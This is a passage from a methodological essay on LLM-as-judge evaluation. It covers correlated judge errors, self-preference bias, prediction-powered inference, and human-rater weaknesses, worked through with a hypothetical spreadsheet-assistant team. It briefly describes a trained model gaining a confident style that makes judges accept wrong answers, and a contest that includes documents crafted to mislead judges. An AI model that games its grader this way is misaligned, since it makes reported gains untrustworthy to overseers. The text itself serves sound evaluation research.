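On Kohli's main dataset, choosing judges from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. The average correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different companies. If each judge errs with probability p and the correlation between two judges' errors is r, the chance that the second judge errs on an item the first got wrong is p + r(1 − p). At the average error rate of 32.5%, that chance is 62% within a company and 59% across companies, compared with 32.5% for independent judges.

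Which two judges were paired mattered much more than which companies made them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60, and when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 73% of the time. For Gemini and Llama 4 Scout, the correlation was 0.16 and that rate was about 43%. Kohli also tested a panel of the most accurate judge from each of the seven companies. It gave 1.93 effective votes, below the average of 2.09 for panels of seven drawn from the nine judges, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

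Using judges from different model families probably reduces shared preferences more than shared errors. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the extra correlation within a company was more than twice as large as on MNLI. Only two pairs of judges came from the same company, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the preference leakage results, where a teacher model's bias towards its students was much weaker in other models from the same company. Changing the family can remove a bias towards one company's style, but it does much less to correct factual errors or labelling habits that most language models have learned from similar data. Even when judges from three families agree unanimously, as in the rubric study's reference panel, they don't provide three independent opinions.

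Agreement between related judges is even weaker evidence for a reported gain. Kohli's percentages describe ordinary items, but a selected set contains more of the outputs that the selection judge overrates, and a related judge will overrate many of them too. The related judge would be just as likely to approve if much of the gain were shared error, though its disapproval would be a real warning.

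## Designs for an independent evaluation

A team that has to work with related judges can still design its evaluation to keep most of the shared error out of the result or to measure it. In a hypothetical project, a team is developing a small model that helps office workers with spreadsheets. It has 100,000 questions with answers, some from web forums and some from older language models. An LLM judge grades the answers, and the team trains the small model on the 10,000 with the highest grades. To find out whether the filtering helped, the team collects 2,200 new questions. An answer scores 1 if it would solve the user's problem and 0 if it wouldn't.

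### The lineage record

The team starts by listing everyone and everything that touched the data, the rubric, the training signal or the final scores:

| Job | Who or what does it | Known ties to the selection judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote some answers in the pool | An older model from company A | Same family |
| Graded the pool (selection judge) | Company A's current model | – |
| Drafted the marking rubric | Company A's current model | Same model |
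| Learns from the filtered data | A small open model from company B | Trained partly on company A's outputs |
| Marks the final test (reporting judge) | Company C's model | None known, training data undisclosed |
| Label a sample of the test | Ten contract raters | None, and they never see a judge's marks |

The list shows where errors could carry over from data selection to evaluation, but it doesn't remove them. Here the weak spot is the rubric, because company C's judge would be applying company A's idea of a good answer. The team therefore has people write a new rubric.

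The record should also state where the ground truth came from. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) discloses that people scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases, and that a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. Every agent and judge in the paper came from one model family. If the paper hadn't disclosed how the cases were labelled, readers would have mistaken agreement between models for agreement with people.

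A record can list only known ties, and company C may have trained its model on much the same web text as company A.

### Baselines and a second filter

The team trains a second copy of the small model on 10,000 random pairs, with the same settings. Comparing the filtered model with this copy, rather than with the untrained model, separates the filter's effect from the effect of training on any 10,000 examples. A third copy, trained on the 10,000 longest answers, would show whether the judge does more than pick long text.

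The evaluation also needs to account for chance differences between training runs. If the share of solved problems has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random seed, the gap between one filtered run and one random run has a standard deviation of 0.028 from this source alone. Averaging three runs of each would cut it to 0.016. More test questions wouldn't reduce this variation, because they only measure the same two runs more precisely.

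None of this touches the error that related judges share. If the selection judge overrates bulleted lists, a relative will still overrate the filtered model compared with the random one. A second filter from another lineage brings part of that error into view. Suppose company D's model also selects 10,000 pairs, and both selection judges mark the models trained on each set:

| Judge | Gain over random, company A's filter | Gain over random, company D's filter |
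|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Company D's model | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Each filter does better than the other when its own judge scores the results, and the home advantage is ½ (0.16 + 0.13 − 0.10 − 0.09) = 0.05. Any error that both companies' models share cancels out of this figure, so the inflation could be larger. This design mainly adds a second pass over the pool and another training run. A team without the resources for these can still have company D's model score the two existing models. A lower gain would be a warning sign of inflation, but it could also mean that company D's judge is less sensitive to any difference.

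Awuni and colleagues suggest a further check for judges whose word probabilities are available. In their panel, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, since good text might also be easier for a judge to predict. But if the filtered model's answers are much more predictable to the reporting judge than the random model's, the team has reason to distrust the gap between the two models' scores.

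### A reserved judge and checkable answers

The team chooses company C's model as the reporting judge before the filtering starts, and uses it for nothing else. That rule is easy to break. If somebody uses company C's marks to choose between two prompts or two saved versions of the trained model, company C's model becomes a selection judge, and its errors enter the final score.

Dietz and colleagues recommend reserving a whole model family for evaluation. One of their case studies is Valence, which makes an AI coach for workplaces. Its LLM judge rated the coach as more effective than people did, so the company now uses separate models for generating and scoring, and calibrates the scores on human labels. Reserving several judges instead of one would help less than one might expect, because a panel of nine may be equivalent to only about two independent votes.

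About 900 of the 2,200 questions ask for a formula, which the team can check without a judge by running it on a test sheet. The judge should still mark these answers. If the filtered model gains 0.10 by the judge's marks and 0.04 by the test sheets, the difference of 0.06 is a direct estimate of the inflation on these questions. It is weak evidence about the other 1,300, which ask for explanations and leave more room for style.

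A team can also start with a known answer and write a question that leads to it. Canva, the design company in the other case study by Dietz and colleagues, has a language model invent a document and then write the queries a user might enter to find it again. For spreadsheets, the team could take a working sheet, break one formula and ask for a repair.

For the explanations, people can write lists of nuggets, as in search evaluation, and a language model can match them against the answers. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a post from the University of New Hampshire, recommends this division of labour because people find matching facts tedious but not deciding which facts matter. It calls language models very reliable at the matching, which is too optimistic for cheap models. In the rubric experiments, a small verifier often gave credit for criteria that an answer only partly met.

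Human-written lists help only if a model can't guess them. To test this, Dietz and colleagues propose having a language model predict the list from the question alone, then scoring all the systems again with the predicted list. If the systems' ranking barely changes, the human list was easy to guess. Dietz concedes that writing material a model can't guess is getting harder.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

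After all these steps, company C's judge may still share errors with company A's. *Prediction-powered inference* measures the average effect of those errors and subtracts it. The team draws 200 of the 2,200 questions at random, and raters mark both models' answers to them. The judge marks all the answers. For each question, take the filtered model's mark minus the random model's mark, which gives −1, 0 or 1. The estimate is then

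gain = mean judge difference on the 2,000 unlabelled questions + mean of (human difference − judge difference) on the 200 labelled ones

Suppose the judge's mean difference is 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correction is −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The corrected gain is 0.07, and its standard error is

√(0.5² / 2,000 + 0.6² / 200) = √(0.000125 + 0.0018) ≈ 0.044

The 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.16, so the data do not establish a gain. They also do not establish that the judge inflated the gain, because the correction has a standard error of 0.042 and the true value could be zero. The judge's marks alone would have made the gain look certain, at 0.12 with a standard error of 0.011.

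Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so a million more judge marks would hardly narrow the interval. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 1,300 labelled questions (0.36 / (0.0004 − 0.000125)).

That number is a reason for the team to doubt its judge. If the human differences themselves have a standard deviation of 0.6, the 200 labels alone would give a standard error of 0.042, slightly lower than that of the combined estimate. The combined estimate can do worse because the plain formula gives the judge full weight even when its marks are mostly noise. With human labels alone, the team would need only 900 questions to reach a standard error of 0.02.

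A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's part by a weight estimated from the labelled data. In this example the best weight is about 0.45, which lowers the standard error to 0.039 and the number of labels needed for 0.02 to about 790. The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between human and judge differences. With n labelled questions out of N in total, the labels are worth

n / (1 − ρ² (1 − n / N))

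Here ρ² is about 0.17, so the 200 labels are as informative with the judge as about 237 would be without it. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) uses simulations to derive a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, the judge makes a set of labels as informative as a set roughly one and a half times as large. By that rule, the spreadsheet team should improve its judge or rely on people.

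The correction removes the judge's average error on these two models, whatever caused it, so the team doesn't need to know whether the judge is related to either model. MintAdjust, by contrast, had to infer one translation metric's error from other metrics that might share it. For the correction to work, the team must draw the 200 questions at random, because a sample of interesting cases would measure the judge's error only on interesting cases. Nobody may adjust the judge's prompt after looking at these questions, or the judge will seem more accurate than it is on the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labelled items per condition and won't calculate anything with fewer than 15.

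A judge that agrees well with people needs the correction too. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on a scale, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. With yes-or-no marks, higher agreement lowered the risk, but a judge with an agreement of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time, compared with 5% for a sound test. This is probably because an accurate judge has little random error to mask its bias. In the spreadsheet test, a bias of 0.05 would put the measured gain more than four standard errors from zero even if there were no real gain.

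### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings. They consider one model whose answers are right or wrong, with true marks for a few answers and a judge's marks for many. They first show that no unbiased method can beat the weighted estimate. Therefore, even with unlimited judge marks, n true marks are equivalent to at most n / (1 − ρ²) true marks used alone, where ρ is now the correlation between true marks and judge marks.

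The rest of the proof bounds ρ². If the judge grades answers correctly at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly, ρ² can't exceed one half. The effective number of labels is then at most twice the actual number.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the judge marks 90 of the 100 answers correctly. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 200 labels are worth at most 360. If it instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five right ones, ρ² falls to 0.20 and the labels are worth about 250. A judge that approves every answer also marks 90 correctly, but it adds nothing. If the model improves and the judge's accuracy keeps matching the model's, the best-case ρ² approaches one half but never exceeds it.

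High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee any saving or a correct ranking. A judge that agrees with the true marks 85% of the time could overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

In practice, the savings were usually below the limit. On the knowledge test MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found a savings factor above two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbots on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two for every model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks increased the savings slightly.

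The limit of a factor of two assumes that judging is about as hard as answering. A judge can save more when checking is much easier or the judge is much stronger than the model, as is probably the case for the small spreadsheet model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of four. The factor of two also applies to one model's score, whereas the team wants the difference between two models' scores. The savings for that difference still depend on ρ², and the team's own figure of 0.17 limits them more tightly than the theorem does.

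### Separating the judge's bias from quality

The corrected estimate gives the size of the gain but doesn't explain why judge and raters differ. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use a regression for that. In simplified form, it is

judge's score = a + b × human score + c × (1 if the judge wrote the answer) + d × (1 if a relative wrote it) + error

The term a accounts for how lenient or strict the judge is, and b for whether it spreads its scores more or less widely than people do. The term c is the extra score a judge gives its own answer over another model's answer that people rate the same. If a is 0, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25, the judge gives an answer that people rate at 0.5 a score of 0.65 if it wrote the answer and 0.40 if another model did.

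Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged all the answers, and three trained raters scored each answer on several qualities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from their own model families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The biases were small, but about as large as the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

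The spreadsheet team can replace the two authorship terms with a single term that equals 1 for answers from the filtered model. Its coefficient estimates how much company C's judge adds to those answers' scores beyond what the raters' assessments explain. The regression can also include length or the number of bullet points, which a simple correction cannot, to show which features affect the judge's scores.

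Random noise in the human scores can make the regression show bias in a fair judge. Suppose the judge is fair and the filtered model is truly better by 0.10, but half of the variation in the human scores is random. The noise halves b, so the human scores account for only 0.05 of the gain, and the other 0.05 appears as bias. In prediction-powered inference, the same noise widens the interval without shifting the corrected estimate. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable ratings can inflate their results, though the pattern held when they replaced the human scores with those of other language models.

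Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, also use reference judgments to separate self-preference from quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* points out that when a judge can't answer a question, it may pick its own wrong answer because it evaluates such questions badly, whoever wrote the answers. After allowing for this, the paper found that only 51% of the examples in earlier work remained statistically significant, although these accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference. The spreadsheet team would want to check whether its judge's apparent bias is concentrated in questions the judge gets wrong.

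### When the same model is good enough

Many developers would find these designs excessive. In *Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?* (2025), Hamel Husain argues that using one model for both is usually fine, because judging is a different task from the one the product performs. He cares about how well the judge matches human labels. He recommends asking the judge narrow yes-or-no questions and measuring two rates on held-out labels. The true positive rate is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the true negative rate is the share of bad answers that it rejects. Bringing in another company's model can take real effort, so he would do it only if the judge can't reach good agreement with the human labels.

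A little algebra supports him, under one condition. If both rates are the same for the two systems being compared, the judge reports

judged difference = (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1) × true difference

With both rates at 90%, a real gain of 0.10 appears as 0.08, regardless of the judge's lineage. This is plausible when a team changes something the judge had no part in, such as the documents a chatbot can look up.

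When the judge has also selected the training data, it is doubtful that its error rates are the same for both models being compared. Suppose a model trained on filtered data and one trained on a random sample both solve 60% of the problems. The judge accepts 90% of the random model's correct answers and rejects 90% of its wrong ones. Filtering has taught the other model a confident style that leads the judge to accept more wrong answers, so the judge still accepts 90% of that model's correct answers but rejects only 70% of its wrong ones. The judge then passes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the random model's answers and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of the filtered model's, an apparent gain of 8 points even though the models are equally accurate. Held-out labels for answers from the random model or the original pool would not have revealed the problem.

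A judge's error rates can differ between the models it marks, even without selection. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers to biology questions from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but the raw marks put it 12 to 13 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 22 to 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model gave estimates too uncertain to be useful. PPI++, which also used labels for each model's own answers, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, so even the best correction doesn't fully make up for a judge this poor. One of the judges was a newer Gemma model, and it also underrated Gemma 3, so a shared lineage is a reason to check for bias but doesn't predict its direction.

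Husain's test therefore works if the labels come from both finished models and the rates are calculated separately for each. The 200 labelled questions would contain about 80 bad answers per model. That is enough to detect a fall in the true negative rate from 90% to 70%, but a fall to 80% could easily be mistaken for chance, and it would still create a false gain of 4 points. An error of that size hardly matters for a dashboard used to spot broken answers, but it could account for most of a claimed 5-point advantage of one filter over another.

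### Weak points of human ratings

Every correction so far relies on the human raters being right, but they may share the judge's preferences. If people also rate a long, confident answer as helpful when its advice doesn't work, the difference in human ratings contains the same error as the difference in the judge's scores, and subtracting one from the other doesn't remove it.

The data of Spiliopoulou and colleagues show how hard it is to detect a preference that judges and human raters share. Their judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the link nearly disappeared once the regression included the human scores. Either the longer answers were better, or the raters liked length as much as the judges did. Their method assumes that people and judges share preferences of this kind. Task outcomes are the best way to separate the two explanations, because a rater who has to try the advice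 in a spreadsheet is harder to impress than one who only reads it.

Raters also disagree with one another. In the same study, all three gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement after correcting for chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Most scores were high, so raters could often agree without telling good answers from bad. Awuni and colleagues used three graduate-level annotators. Under rules set in advance, they excluded one for leaving no notes, reporting nearly the same confidence every time and agreeing poorly with the others. The remaining two agreed on 66.5% of the items.

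The best way to spend a fixed rating budget depends on the method. For prediction-powered inference, it is usually better to collect one rating each for more questions than several each for fewer. For the regression, several ratings per answer are worth paying for because they reduce the noise that looks like bias.

A rater may also rely on a language model. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first were much more likely to agree with it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. They call this the rubber-stamp effect. Hiding the judge's marks from raters prevents the simplest form of it, but a contract rater working at home can still paste the question into a chatbot, in which case the label comes from another LLM judge, possibly one from company A.

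Labels that raters copy from a chatbot do more harm than careless ones. Suppose the true correction is −0.05, and 40% of the labels come from a chatbot that agrees with the reporting judge. The correction shrinks to −0.03, and the corrected gain rises from 0.07 to 0.09. The standard error also shrinks, because the copied labels always match the judge's, so the gain looks both larger and more precise. Dietz and colleagues suggest planting deliberate errors among model-generated labels and rewarding raters who catch them. That works when raters review a model's verdicts. To check whether raters consult a model in private, the team could have some of the same answers rated under supervision and compare the two sets of labels.

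### Fresh labels in each cycle

The correction of −0.05 applies only to two models. When the team filters new data next year, the judge's error on the new model may be different, and the team can't measure that error with the old labels. Dietz's advice to collect new human judgments in every cycle therefore applies here too.

Dietz and colleagues propose an annual contest for search. Some teams would submit search systems, others would submit LLM judges, and others would submit documents altered to mislead both the systems and the judges. Each year, people would label new results, and researchers would use the judge that best matched those labels until the next round. Agreement with people on the ranking of systems would not be enough. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of dialogue metrics in which correlations on individual labels were as low as 0.12 even when the rankings matched perfectly.

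New labels bring new raters, and if next year's raters are stricter, a better model could appear to have got worse. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate language models on executives' decisions, warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that newer models can't feasibly be added once the original experts are unavailable. The spreadsheet team can guard against a change in strictness by mixing some of last year's answers in with the new ones, without telling the raters which are which. Any change in the marks for the old answers then comes from the raters.
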